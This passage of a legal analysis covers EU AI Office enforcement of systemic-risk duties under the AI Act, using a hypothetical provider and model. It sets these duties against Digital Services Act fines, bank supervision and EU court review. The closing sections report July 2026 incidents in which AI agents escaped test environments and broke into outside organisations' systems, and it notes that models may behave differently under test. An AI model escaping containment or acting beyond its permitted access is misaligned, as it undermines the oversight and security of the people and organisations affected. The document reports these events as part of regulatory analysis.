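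Article 93 is the strongest support for letting the Commission judge the risk afresh, because its conditions for requesting mitigation or a recall do not depend on what the provider concluded or how carefully. The Commission could hardly decide that a recall was necessary without forming its own view of the danger.

A reasonableness standard fits Article 101 better, because the article allows fines only for intent or negligence. A provider that made a defensible choice between two margins was not negligent just because the Office prefers the other one.

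The wording therefore suggests that the Commission could rely on its own view of the risk when requesting better mitigation for the future, but that to fine a provider for weak mitigation, it would have to show that a careful provider would have acted differently.

### Expertise, proof and fair warning

Norda's staff know more about Heron than the AI Office does, which is a reason for the Office to be cautious about replacing their estimates. But checking whether a conclusion follows from the evidence takes less expertise than producing the evidence. The Office also has knowledge that Norda lacks, because it receives Model Reports from all the signatories. If most of them allow 10 points for missed capabilities and Norda allows 5, the Office has a good reason to ask why. Such comparisons help the Office apply the standard of reasonableness. To exercise fresh judgement, it would usually have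 to test the model or appoint experts to do so.

Expertise cannot settle how much danger the public should accept. Palumbo, whose work Hacker and colleagues discuss, asks how much political discretion vague rules on systemic risk delegate, and to whom. That concern is a fair objection to the Commission judging acceptable risk afresh, since the legislature never told it what chance of an attack is too high. But it also applies to Norda, which is even less accountable to the public.

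The burden of proof also affects the choice, because an EU authority that wants to fine a company has to prove the infringement. In *Hüls* (Case C-199/92 P, 1999), the Court of Justice applied the presumption of innocence to competition fines, so any doubt benefits the company. The presumption probably also applies to fines under Article 101. The table shows what the Commission would have to prove under each standard, and how well Norda could have known the rule before it released Heron.

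| Standard | What the Commission must prove | Can the provider know the rule in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | A required decision, reason or record is missing | Yes, from the Code's list of required contents |
| Soundness | The evidence does not support the conclusion | Mostly, because it can check its own reasoning |
| Reasonableness | No careful provider would have accepted the risk | Partly, from published research and common practice |
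| Fresh judgement | The risk is higher than the Office considers acceptable | Only if the Office has published its limit |

Suppose two equally good experts disagree about Heron, one estimating 49% and the other 62%. The Commission could not safely fine Norda based on the higher figure, because it would not have proved that figure right. It could still use the figure to support a request for a filter, because a request requires a serious and substantiated concern, not proof that the danger exists.

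If the Commission had to prove how dangerous the model was in every case, a provider could benefit from not finding out. Norda could skip a difficult test and then point out that nobody had shown Heron to be dangerous. The soundness standard removes that advantage, because skipping the test itself makes Norda's decision unsound.

Companies also need to know what the law requires before an authority punishes them. Completeness is the most predictable standard, but a provider could comply by writing down a bad reason. Soundness and reasonableness are less precise, but courts already hold companies to similar standards in negligence cases. Fining Norda for past conduct on the basis of fresh judgement would be unfair if Norda could learn the Office's limit only after releasing Heron. Basing a request on fresh judgement is much less unfair, because Norda can carry out the request before it risks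 a fine.

The AI Office should therefore substitute its own judgement for the provider's only when it issues requests or restrictions. Before fining a provider for poor mitigation, it should have to find at least that the provider's reasoning was unsound or its decision unreasonable. The AI Office could narrow the difference between the two standards by publishing the margins and limits it considers adequate. Providers would then know that they need a good explanation for departing from them.

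### The first decisions under the Digital Services Act

The Commission already reviews companies' judgements of systemic risk under the Digital Services Act. That law requires the largest online platforms to assess such risks diligently (Article 34) and to reduce them with effective measures (Article 35). inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien*, a German news report from early December 2026, counts 20 preliminary findings of a breach but fines against only three companies. A preliminary finding sets out the Commission's case, and the company can reply before the Commission decides.

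| Date | Company | Decision | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | AliExpress | Binding commitments, mainly on reporting tools and transparency | Mostly procedural |
| December 2025 | X | €120 million fine for transparency failures | Mostly procedural |
| May 2026 | Temu | €200 million fine for a poor risk assessment | Procedural, with a standard of quality |
| July 2026 | AliExpress | €550 million fine for poor risk assessment and mitigation | Both |
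| November 2026 | Temu | Preliminary finding on mitigation | Substantive |
| November 2026 | Meta | Binding commitments on reporting illegal content and handling complaints | Mostly procedural |
| December 2026 | Meta | Preliminary findings on risk assessment and mitigation for scam advertisements | Both |

The fine on X is weak evidence of how closely the Commission will review a company's view of risk, because none of the three breaches involved X's risk assessment. The Commission objected to gaps in X's public archive of advertisements, barriers for researchers who wanted data, and a paid blue checkmark that it found deceptive. The checkmark finding was more substantive than the other two because it concerned a design's effect on users.

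The case of Temu, an online marketplace, is much closer to Article 55. Temu had written a risk assessment in 2024, so it would probably have passed a test of completeness. The European Commission's *Commission fines Temu €200 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists three faults in the assessment. Temu relied on general information about online shopping instead of evidence about its own service. It seriously underestimated how often customers would come across illegal products. It also failed to examine properly how its recommendations and influencer promotions could spread these products.

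The Commission reached these conclusions through a soundness review, in which it checked the estimate in Temu's report against its own tests. An independent organisation bought products on Temu for the Commission and tested them. A very high percentage of the selected phone chargers failed basic safety tests, and many of the baby toys contained too much of a harmful chemical or had parts that could choke a child. Data from customs and product-safety authorities also supported the Commission's conclusions.

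Temu called the fine disproportionate and said the decision concerned its first assessment and did not reflect its current systems, as Jahangir reports in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine* (2026). The Commission had opened the case 19 months earlier. A provider of AI models could argue more strongly that a decision was out of date, because it might have replaced the model in question twice in that time.

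Temu then had to submit an action plan, which the Commission accepted in October 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law*, Temu will carry out an analysis specific to its platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce the risk. It has four months to produce an interim assessment. Temu will therefore still assess the risk itself, even though the Commission rejected its earlier judgement.

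### AliExpress and the first fine for weak mitigation

AliExpress, another online marketplace, settled part of its case in June 2025 by offering commitments. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts commitments offered by AliExpress under the Digital Services Act* explains that an independent trustee monitors the company's compliance and reports to the Commission every year. A breach of these commitments can lead to a fine, whereas it is unclear whether a breach of commitments under the AI Act can.

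The commitments did not cover AliExpress's duties to assess and mitigate the risk of illegal products. The Commission pursued those separately, and in July 2026 it imposed the largest fine so far under the Digital Services Act. It was also the first fine for inadequate mitigation, since those on X and Temu concerned other duties. In *Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission found that the company had failed to take effective measures to reduce the risk.

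CDE Almería's *La Comisión multa a AliExpress con 550 millones de euros* describes two flaws in AliExpress's assessment. The company had not realistically compared the number of its moderators with their workload. It also measured its moderation with a single indicator that did not show whether illegal products appeared or came back in a similar form.

The findings on mitigation concerned what happened on the platform. Illegal products stayed online for weeks after AliExpress had detected them. Shops it had penalised for selling such products kept trading. Sellers could avoid safety checks by listing a product in the wrong category, and AliExpress had too few staff to catch them. Its system for keeping out counterfeits was also understaffed and easy to get around.

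Mondaq's *DSA Risk Assessment Failures* concludes that the Commission treated staffing as a question of compliance rather than business judgement. This matters because a company could otherwise describe almost any weak safeguard as a decision about how to use its resources. AliExpress objected that the fine ignored its "sound risk management framework", according to Jahangir's *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (2026). If the Commission took the same approach to Article 55, a provider could not defend a weak filter by pointing to a well-written Framework.

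The Commission showed that particular measures did not work and that AliExpress had not applied some of its own rules, so it did not need to decide what share of illegal products would have been acceptable. This is closer to reviewing whether AliExpress acted reasonably than to judging the acceptable risk afresh, since a careful marketplace would have closed the penalised shops whatever level of risk it was willing to accept. The Commission also reduced the fine because the law was new.

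Two later cases suggest that AliExpress was not an exception. In November 2026, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Temu in breach of the Digital Services Act* criticised Temu's product checks, moderation and penalties for sellers. Lewis Silkin's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds Temu In Breach Of The Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that Temu had identified toys, electronics and cosmetics as high-risk but did not prioritise them for physical checks. Temu also penalised individual shops rather than the traders behind them, so a trader who lost one shop could keep selling through another. The equivalent for an AI provider would be to name biological weapons as a serious risk but test the model no more thoroughly for that risk than for any other.

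In December, Meta received preliminary findings on scam advertisements. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* describes millions of deceptive advertisements that users in the EU saw billions of times. Three days earlier, Meta had settled a different case by making commitments on reporting tools and complaints, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. As with AliExpress, the Commission settled the more procedural matters and kept the dispute about mitigation open.

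### How much of this carries over to AI models

These decisions are good evidence that the Commission will not accept a risk assessment simply because a company has completed one. They are less useful for predicting how it would treat a well-supported judgement such as Norda's 49%. Temu and AliExpress had made mistakes that an outsider could demonstrate, and other EU laws already made the products illegal, whereas no other law sets a limit on a language model's virology capabilities.

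The Commission could also check the platforms' claims cheaply by buying chargers and testing them. It can similarly test a filter by counting how many dangerous questions get through. Checking claims about loss of control would be much harder, because the feared event has never happened and a model might behave differently during a test. Article 35 also requires measures to be "effective", which Article 55(1)(b) does not.

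Unlike AI providers, platforms must also pay for a yearly independent audit of their compliance under the Digital Services Act. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes how Pornhub refused to verify the age of all its visitors, arguing that this would push people towards less safe sites and threaten adults' privacy. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year running. The Code requires outside evaluators to test models, but it does not require an independent auditor to judge whether the provider's final decision was right.

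The approach may also change on appeal. AliExpress said that it planned to challenge its fine, according to DW.

### What a bank supervisor can do that the AI Office cannot

Banking supervision is an example of routine fresh judgement. The European Central Bank (ECB) supervises more than 100 of the largest banks in the euro area. Each bank must hold capital, mostly shareholders' money and past profits, that can absorb losses. The legal minimum is 8% of its risk-weighted assets, which are its loans and investments adjusted for risk.

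A bank must also estimate how much capital it needs for risks that the minimum does not cover. The ECB reviews the estimate every year and then sets its own figure. Suppose a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion. The minimum is €8 billion, and the bank thinks it needs another €1 billion. The ECB studies the bank's reasoning, compares the bank with others and decides that it needs another €2 billion. The bank must then hold at least €10 billion, plus the general buffers that apply to all banks.

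The ECB can do this without proving that the bank broke a rule. Article 16 of Regulation (EU) No 1024/2013, which created the ECB's supervisory role, lets it act when it determines that a bank's capital and procedures do not ensure sound coverage of its risks. The legislature therefore expressly gave the supervisor the final judgement. The AI Office has some comparable powers, but they are weaker or harder to use.

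| Power | ECB | AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Control over entry to the market | A bank needs a licence, which the ECB can withdraw | A provider needs no approval before release, but the Commission can request a withdrawal |
| An individual requirement | The ECB can set extra capital after its regular review | The Commission can request mitigation after an evaluation raises serious concern |
| A common measure | Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | None |
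| Control over the firm's own methods | A bank needs permission to use its own models to calculate the minimum | A provider chooses its own tests and tiers |
| Pressure to comply | The ECB can impose penalties that grow each day | The Commission can impose a fine, but apparently not a daily penalty |

The AI Office can demand documents and inspect a model closely, but it mainly lacks a licence it can refuse, a common measure of risk and an express power to set a limit for each company. Hacker and colleagues report the view that financial regulators have fairly explicit mandates and sets of indicators, while the AI Act leaves systemic risk underspecified.

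Capital also protects against many kinds of loss, an advantage that no legislature could give to AI safeguards. A billion euros of capital absorbs losses from bad mortgages as well as from a failed trading desk, so the ECB does not have to predict which will occur. A filter that blocks questions about biological viruses, however, does nothing to stop a cyberattack. To replace Norda's judgement, the AI Office therefore has to identify the particular danger and find a safeguard that works against it.

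A mistaken withdrawal would also do more harm than a mistaken capital requirement. If the ECB asks for half a percentage point too much capital, the bank loses some profit and can argue for a lower figure the next year. If the Commission wrongly makes Norda withdraw Heron, Norda may lose its main product, and every company that built on Heron has to find another model. A request for a specific filter or for limits on certain users is much closer to what the ECB does, and would be easier to justify when the evidence is uncertain.

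## How closely will the EU courts check the AI Office?

A provider that disagrees with the Commission about a filter or a recall can take the dispute to the EU courts. The judges check closely whether the Commission had the power to act, followed the right procedure and got the facts right. But if a decision depends on a complex technical judgement, they overturn that judgement only for a manifest error of assessment, which roughly means that the evidence cannot support the conclusion. They do not overturn it just because they would have reached a different one.

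### Bringing a case

Suppose the Commission requests that Norda, the invented company from the earlier sections, strengthen the filter on its model Heron. Norda could bring an action for annulment in the General Court under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. It would sue the Commission, not the AI Office.

The EU courts can review every decision the Commission takes under the Act, according to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon's *Recital 169*. Norda has two months from notification of the decision to challenge it, plus ten days that the court's rules add for distance. It can argue that the Commission lacked the power to act, broke an essential procedural rule, misapplied the law or misused its powers. A manifest error of assessment counts as misapplying the law.

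The General Court can annul a decision but cannot write a new one, so the Commission can try again with better reasons. The European Court of Justice case *ECB v Crédit lyonnais* (2023) shows how long this can take. In 2016 the ECB refused the French banking group Crédit agricole an exemption from a rule on calculating its leverage. The General Court annulled the refusal in July 2018, and the group applied again. In May 2019 the ECB granted the full exemption to every company in the group except Crédit lyonnais, which received 66% of it. Crédit lyonnais then sued, and the case lasted until 2023.

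The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law. If the General Court accepted that the Commission's experts got answers past Heron's filter 41% of the time, Norda could not challenge that finding on appeal unless the General Court had clearly distorted the evidence.

### Suspending the decision in the meantime

Norda would have to comply while the case continued, unless a judge suspended the decision. To get a suspension, a company must show that its case has some merit and that waiting for the judgment would cause it serious and irreparable harm. The judge also weighs that harm against the public interest.

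In 1998 the Council banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. Pfizer, the world's only producer of one of them, and Alpharma, which made another, asked the Court of First Instance to suspend the ban. The court's President refused, according to the European Court of Justice's *Press Release No 48/99* (1999). The companies could still sell the products outside the Community (now the EU) and had not proved that their factories would close. The ban was also due to be re-examined by the end of 2000. The President added that public health took precedence over economic interests.

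Amazon also lost a more recent case, under the Digital Services Act. In September 2023 the President of the General Court suspended its duty to publish an archive of its advertisements. The Vice-President of the Court of Justice lifted the suspension in March 2024, despite accepting that Amazon might suffer serious and irreparable harm, because a delay of several years would undermine the law's aims.

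Norda would probably get the same answer if the Commission recalled Heron because of a biological risk, since Norda could still sell the model outside the EU. Its best argument would be that AI models age quickly. In the antibiotics case, the President accepted that an irreversible loss of market share could justify a suspension, and a model that stayed off the market for two years might have no customers left. The Commission could weaken this argument by setting an early date to review the recall.

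### Can a company challenge a "request"?

Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" measures, but a company can challenge only an act that has binding legal effects and clearly changes its legal position. The Court of Justice set out this test in *IBM* (Case 60/81, 1981), where it held that IBM could not challenge the Commission's preliminary charges in a competition case because they were only a step towards a later decision. In *Belgium v Commission* (Case C-16/16 P, 2018), the Court also rejected a challenge to a recommendation on online gambling, because the Commission had not intended it to be binding.

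A request under Article 93 is much closer to an order. The Commission must tell the provider how to challenge it, and a provider that ignores it risks a fine. The courts also judge an act by its effects, whatever it is called. The Commission could argue that Norda should wait and challenge the fine instead, but Norda would have to disobey the request and risk a penalty to find out whether the request was lawful. In *Unibet* (Case C-432/05, 2007), which concerned national gambling law, the Court of Justice held that risking penalties should not be a company's only way to test a rule.

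A formal request under Article 93 can therefore probably be challenged in court. Norda should assume that it can and sue within the time limit, because EU law normally treats an individual decision as final once the limit has passed.

It is less certain whether companies can challenge requests for information in court. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office titled its first requests, from August 2026, "Simple request for information". In competition law, a company can challenge a request in court, and be fined for ignoring it, if the request is made by formal decision but not if it is a simple request.

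Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes a similar distinction for certain AI systems that the Office supervises. For general-purpose models, however, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with a request under Article 91 and does not distinguish between the two types, so a provider that ignores a "simple" request also risks a fine.

Earlier steps, such as opening proceedings, are harder to challenge. The headnote of the EU General Court's *Apple Inc. v European Commission* (2026) lists "Act not open to challenge" alongside the opening and closure of a market investigation. This suggests that Apple tried to challenge at least one step with no binding effect of its own.

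### What the Commission must do before it decides

When judges defer to an authority's technical judgement, they insist more strongly on fair procedure. The leading example is the European Court of Justice's *Technische Universität München v Hauptzollamt München-Mitte* (1991). The university had imported a Japanese electron microscope for research. Scientific instruments were free of customs duty unless a manufacturer in the Community made one of equivalent scientific value. The Commission decided that a Philips microscope was equivalent, so the university was charged DM 31,110 in duty. The German court hearing the dispute doubted whether judges should defer to the Commission on such questions at all.

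The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission needed some discretion, but declared its decision invalid because of three procedural faults. The Commission always followed its group of experts, but nothing showed that these experts knew enough about the relevant sciences or had consulted people who did. The university, which knew best what it needed the microscope for, had no chance to put its case to the experts. The Commission had also copied its reasons from an earlier decision.

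Norda could therefore win without proving that Heron was safe. If the Commission had relied only on software engineers to judge whether Heron's answers would help someone make a virus, it would not have examined that question properly. It could also lose if it had withheld its test results from Norda or reused its reasons from a case about another company's model.

The Commission lost part of a case against Meta in June 2026 because of a similar fault. It had designated Meta as a "gatekeeper" for Marketplace and Messenger, which brought both services under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on the power of large digital platforms. The General Court annulled the designation for Marketplace because, as Digital Watch's *EU court annuls Meta Marketplace designation* explains, the Commission had not concretely analysed changes Meta made to the service in July 2023. The court upheld the designation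 for Messenger because Meta had not sufficiently supported its arguments against the law's presumptions.

The Commission would therefore need to assess the current version of Heron. If Norda had updated the filter two months before the decision, the Commission would have to explain why the update did not solve the problem.

Not every mistake leads to annulment. In July 2024 the General Court found some errors in the Commission's reasoning for designating TikTok's owner, ByteDance, as a gatekeeper, but upheld the designation because the errors did not affect the result.

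### Acting before the science is settled

Pfizer also lost its main case, *Pfizer Animal Health* (Case T-13/99), in 2002. Scientists feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant to Pfizer's antibiotic, virginiamycin, and pass that resistance to humans, making some human medicines less effective. Nobody had proved that this happened. The EU's own scientific committee found the evidence insufficient and did not advise a ban, according to the court's press release, published in Times Higher Education as *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002).

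The Court of First Instance upheld the ban under the precautionary principle, which lets a public authority act against a risk before scientists have established how real or serious it is. The authority must still have evidence beyond conjecture, and it may not demand zero risk. It must carry out as thorough a scientific assessment as the urgency allows. It can depart from its scientists' advice only after carefully examining their reasoning.

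The sister judgment, the Court of First Instance's *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), states more explicitly that the public authority decides what probability and severity of harm are "no longer acceptable for society". The authority has broad discretion in making that decision. The judges also assess the decision on the information that was or should have been available at the time, so later evidence that a banned product was harmless would not make the ban unlawful.

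On this reasoning, the Commission would not have to wait for someone to make a virus with Heron. Tests showing that people can get past the filter, together with evidence that the answers help amateurs in a laboratory, would be more than conjecture. A warning that Heron might copy itself to other computers would be conjecture if no test or other evidence suggested that it could.

The antibiotics cases are an imperfect precedent for the AI Act. They concerned legislation that the Council adopted under the common agricultural policy, where it has especially broad discretion. Under the AI Act, by contrast, the Commission would be applying conditions that the legislature had already set, including "serious and substantiated concern" before it requests mitigation. The precautionary principle is also best established for health and the environment, so it supports action against a biological risk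 more clearly than action against political manipulation.

Precaution also cannot give the Commission a power it lacks. In *Artegodan* (Joined Cases T-74/00), also decided in 2002, the Court of First Instance annulled Commission decisions withdrawing several anti-obesity drugs from the market. The court held that the Community could not act beyond its powers, and that a mere change in the consensus about how well the drugs worked did not justify withdrawing them. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment in 2003 because the Commission had lacked the power to act.

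The General Court was similarly strict about the Digital Services Act in September 2025. It annulled the supervisory fees that the Commission had charged Meta and TikTok, because the Commission had set out its method of calculating them in the wrong type of legal act. The legal basis for interim orders against AI models is uncertain, and these cases suggest that the Commission could lose a case about such an order even if it had excellent evidence of danger.

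### Evidence, prediction and the limits of review

The Commission often has to predict what will happen if it does nothing. In one such case, Agence Europe's *European Commission loses appeal for annulment of Court of First Instance ruling* (2005) reports, the Commission blocked a merger between Tetra Laval, the world leader in carton packaging, and Sidel, the leading French maker of equipment for plastic drinks bottles. The Commission expected Tetra Laval to use its dominance in cartons to push customers towards Sidel's machines, for example by tying sales together or charging very low prices. The Court of First Instance annulled the decision.

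In *Commission of the European Communities v Tetra Laval BV* (2005), the Court of Justice dismissed the Commission's appeal and held that judges must check whether the evidence is "factually accurate, reliable and consistent", whether it includes all the relevant information and whether it can support the conclusion. Good evidence is especially important when a prediction depends on a long and uncertain chain of cause and effect.

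The Commission's evidence for one of its arguments was accurate but insufficient. It claimed that the bottle machines for products such as juice were a distinct, specialised type. One machine designed for fizzy drinks could indeed not fill juice bottles, but the Court of First Instance held that this was far from proving that the machines in general could not handle several kinds of drink.

A case about Heron would have the same difficulty. A score of 41% with the filter on shows that users can get correct answers, but not that an amateur could follow them, obtain the materials, make a virus and spread it. The Commission would need evidence for those steps too, such as a study comparing how well novices do laboratory work with and without the model.

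The Commission's evidence doesn't have to cover everything. In *Tetra Laval*, the Court held that the Commission did not have to work out, for each merger, how far the risk of detection and punishment would deter illegal conduct. By analogy, the Commission could probably ask for a better filter without first estimating how many would-be attackers the police would catch. But it could not reject a remedy from Norda just because the remedy was a promise about future conduct.

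*Tetra Laval* gives judges a lot of room to question the Commission's evidence. The law firm WilmerHale's *Antitrust and Competition Law Update* (2005) concluded that the Court of Justice would generally not consider appeals arguing that the lower court had examined a merger decision too closely. But in 2023, the Court upheld such an appeal in a banking case, *ECB v Crédit lyonnais*.

A leverage ratio compares a bank's capital with its total exposures. French banks must transfer part of certain savings deposits to a public institution, the Caisse des dépôts, and Crédit lyonnais wanted to leave those sums out of the calculation. The ECB let it leave out only 66% of them. It thought it unlikely but possible that savers would suddenly withdraw their money and the bank would have to sell assets cheaply before the Caisse repaid it.

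The General Court annulled the decision, reasoning that mass withdrawals were less likely than with ordinary deposits because the French state guaranteed these savings and people regarded them as a safe investment in a crisis. The European Court of Justice set that judgment aside because the General Court had replaced the ECB's assessment of the risk with its own without identifying a manifest error. The General Court had weighed the same facts differently, without showing that the ECB's facts were wrong or incomplete.

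Suppose the Commission and Norda agree about Heron's test results, but the Commission adds a safety margin of 24 points and Norda adds 11. A judge who found Norda's margin more convincing could not annul a mitigation request for that reason alone. Norda would need to show, for example, that the Commission had counted the same source of error twice or had ignored a test that contradicted its figure.

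The two judgments use the same test for evidence, but it is often hard to tell evidence that cannot support a conclusion from evidence that merely fails to persuade the judge. The courts may also give the Commission less freedom than the ECB had. Crédit lyonnais asked for an exemption that the ECB had broad discretion to refuse, whereas Norda would be defending a product already on the market. The General Court will probably check closely whether the conditions in Article 93 are met, but leave the Commission more freedom to choose the margin and the safeguard.

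### Why fines are different

Article 101(5) of the Act gives the Court of Justice of the European Union "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. The Court may cancel, reduce or increase a fine, so judges can set the amount themselves instead of sending the case back to the Commission.

Suppose the Commission fines Norda €200 million for a weak filter and missing test records, and the General Court finds that the Commission proved only the records breach. The court could annul the finding about the filter and set a fine of, say, €30 million for the records. Norda also risks an increase by asking for a reduction, although the court rarely raises fines.

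The word "unlimited" applies only to the amount of the fine. In *Galp Energía España* (Case C-603/13 P, 2016), the Court of Justice held that this power does not let judges change the infringement that the Commission found. If the Commission fined Norda for a weak filter, the General Court could not uphold the fine on the ground that Norda had also neglected cybersecurity, and it could not reassess Heron from scratch. It would review the finding of infringement under Article 263, as it would any other decision.

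That review is still demanding. In *KME Germany* (Case C-272/09 P, 2011), a competition case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission's discretion does not excuse judges from reviewing the law and the facts in depth. The courts will therefore probably defer less to the Commission over a fine than over a request for a better filter.

Norda also benefits from the presumption of innocence. In *CRAM and Rheinzink* (1984), the Court of Justice annulled part of a competition decision because the companies had offered another plausible explanation for conduct that the Commission had treated as collusion. Norda might similarly argue that its filter failed in the Commission's tests because the experts had used settings unavailable to ordinary users. Unless the Commission could rule that out, it would struggle to prove that the filter was inadequate in normal use.

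Norda could also argue that "assess and mitigate" is too vague to support a fine. In *Könecke* (Case 117/83, 1984), the Court of Justice held that a penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis. But open wording alone does not make a rule invalid. In *Evonik Degussa* (Case C-266/06 P, 2008), the Court upheld a broadly worded power to fine companies, partly because a careful business could foresee how the Commission would use it.

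Article 55 would probably pass that test in an obvious case, such as when a company ignored repeated warnings about a broken filter. It would be much weaker support for a fine based on a risk limit the Commission had never published.

### Pending cases

No challenge to a decision about a general-purpose AI model appears to have reached the EU courts by early December 2026, when the Commission had held its enforcement powers for only four months. The first useful guidance may therefore come from the challenge to the Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against X. Agence Europe's *X challenges €120 million fine imposed on it under DSA* reports that X, Elon Musk and xAI Holdings each brought a case on 16 February 2026.

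According to RBC's *Маск и xAI подали в суд на Еврокомиссию* (2026), a Russian news report, the applicants say the Commission relied on evidence it had not shown them and denied them full access to its file. A ruling on this point would also matter for AI cases, because a provider's own staff see only part of the Commission's file.

The cases could also affect the size of AI fines. According to the notice on EUR-Lex, one applicant objects to treating related companies as a single "provider". The AI Act uses the same word when it caps fines at 3% of a provider's turnover. If a court counted only the subsidiary that released a model, and that subsidiary had little revenue of its own, the maximum fine could be far lower. But the cases concern a different law, so a ruling would not settle what "provider" means in the AI Act.

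A challenge by AliExpress to its fine would be a much closer precedent for how judges review a company's risk assessment than X's case about transparency.

### What the Commission's file would need to contain

For a request to strengthen Heron's filter, the Commission would need a file along these lines:

| What the file needs | Example for Heron |
|---|---|
| A clear legal basis | An evaluation under Article 92, followed by a request under Article 93(1)(b) |
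| Tests of the current product | The questions, answers, settings and filter version behind the 41% result |
| Suitable experts | Virologists as well as security specialists, with details of their contracts with providers |
| Evidence linking the model to harm | A study of whether Heron helps novices with laboratory work |
| A stated limit on acceptable risk | The amount of help to a novice that the Commission considers too much, with reasons |
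| An answer to the provider's evidence | Why the Commission rejects Norda's smaller safety margin |
| A comparison of remedies | Why a cheaper change to the filter would not be enough |

For a fine, the file would also have to prove Norda's fault and show what a competent provider would have done.

If the Commission has a good file, limited review favours it in a dispute about future safeguards. Norda would have to show that the Commission's judgement was untenable, and evidence that an expert preferred a different margin would not be enough. The courts do not owe similar deference to Norda's acceptance determination, because the discretion they protect belongs to the public authority. If the file is thin, Norda has the advantage, because it can win by pointing to a missing study or an unanswered objection without the judges deciding whether Heron is dangerous.

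The length of court proceedings also helps the Commission. Pfizer waited almost four years from the ban to the judgment. If Norda's case took that long, Norda would probably have replaced Heron before the court ruled. Even if Norda won, it could recover its losses from the EU only by showing a sufficiently serious breach of the law. If the Commission asked for an affordable repair to the filter, Norda would usually be better off making it than suing.

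## Does the AI Office have the means and the will to enforce the duty?

The AI Office used its new powers within a month of getting them, sending some of the leading developers formal requests for information, partly about the quality of their safeguards. But by early December 2026 the Commission had not announced any model evaluations, formal proceedings or fines under Chapter V. Four months is too short to conclude that the AI Office will not enforce Article 55. Its response to the incidents of summer 2026, its staffing and the political pressure on it are better evidence of what it will do.

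### The first requests for information

The Office had sent its first requests by 26 August 2026. In an interview published that day, Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission had used its powers for the first time that week, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman confirmed the requests the same day. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers, dates the requests to 24 August. Mondaq gives 29 August, which the Commission's statements rule out.

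The Office sent questions about safety to some developers of the most advanced models. Virkkunen did not name them, but she said the Commission had not written to every provider because it had already been in close dialogue with some for months. The Office sent a separate set of questions, about copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

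| Subject | What the Commission wants to know | Kind of duty |
|---|---|---|
| Security | How the company prevents people, or an AI, from stealing the model | Substantive: protection must be adequate |
| External evaluation | How much access outside evaluators get, and what the company does with their recommendations | Procedural, with a standard of quality |
| Monitoring after release | How the company keeps track of what people do with the model | Procedural, with a standard of quality |
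| Training data and copyright | Whether the company has published its summary, and how it complies with copyright law | Mostly procedural |

The questions about training summaries are the easiest to enforce, because an official can check a company's website for the summary. The security questions come closest to testing whether a model is safe. But a request for information produces only the company's own description of its safeguards, which can be complete and accurate even if the safeguards are weak. To find out whether they are weak, the Office would have to compare the company's answers with those of other companies or test the model.

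No company's reply has become public. According to Euractiv, if a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and fine the company if it ignores that one too. Article 101 does not require a second request before a fine, so sending one would give the company an extra chance.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic then disclosed that some of its Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. OpenAI had run its test without the usual safeguards because it wanted to measure everything the models could do, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*.

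Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before they informed the public (*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, The Indian Express). The Commission could not compel anyone to answer its questions until two days later. One official said the Commission would see whether it needed to follow up more formally.

The Commission's tone hardened over the summer. On 23 July, its spokesman Thomas Regnier praised its "good collaboration" with OpenAI. By mid-September, a spokesman was saying it was high time for providers to get their most advanced models under control, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

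In October, *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Euronews report that the AI Office was investigating both companies and had sent them requests for information. The companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered these insufficient. If the report is right, cooperating did not protect them from formal questions. Virkkunen said the same month that the security requests covered whether companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

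### Did Article 55 apply?

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers incidents of this kind. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before release, but not testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026) reports that it is unclear how this applies when a model escapes from a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. Article 3(57) describes real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation, so an accidental escape does not fit the definition well. Some lawmakers and lawyers have asked whether the EU should change the law.

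Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack* reports that a Commission official said the Act can apply if a model escapes from testing and affects the EU market. The Commission had not found a breach at that point. The official's reading fits the Act's aims, but it is hard to reconcile with the wording if the company has never supplied the escaped model to anyone.

The case for applying Article 55 is much stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol than for the other OpenAI model. Sol was already on sale in Europe, as European Digital SME Alliance's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. The exemption covers only work before release, so OpenAI's duties for Sol applied during the test. OpenAI could reply that it tested a version without safeguards, which its customers never receive. But the Code calls for testing such versions to assess the model that customers do receive, so it would be odd to treat the two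 as different models.

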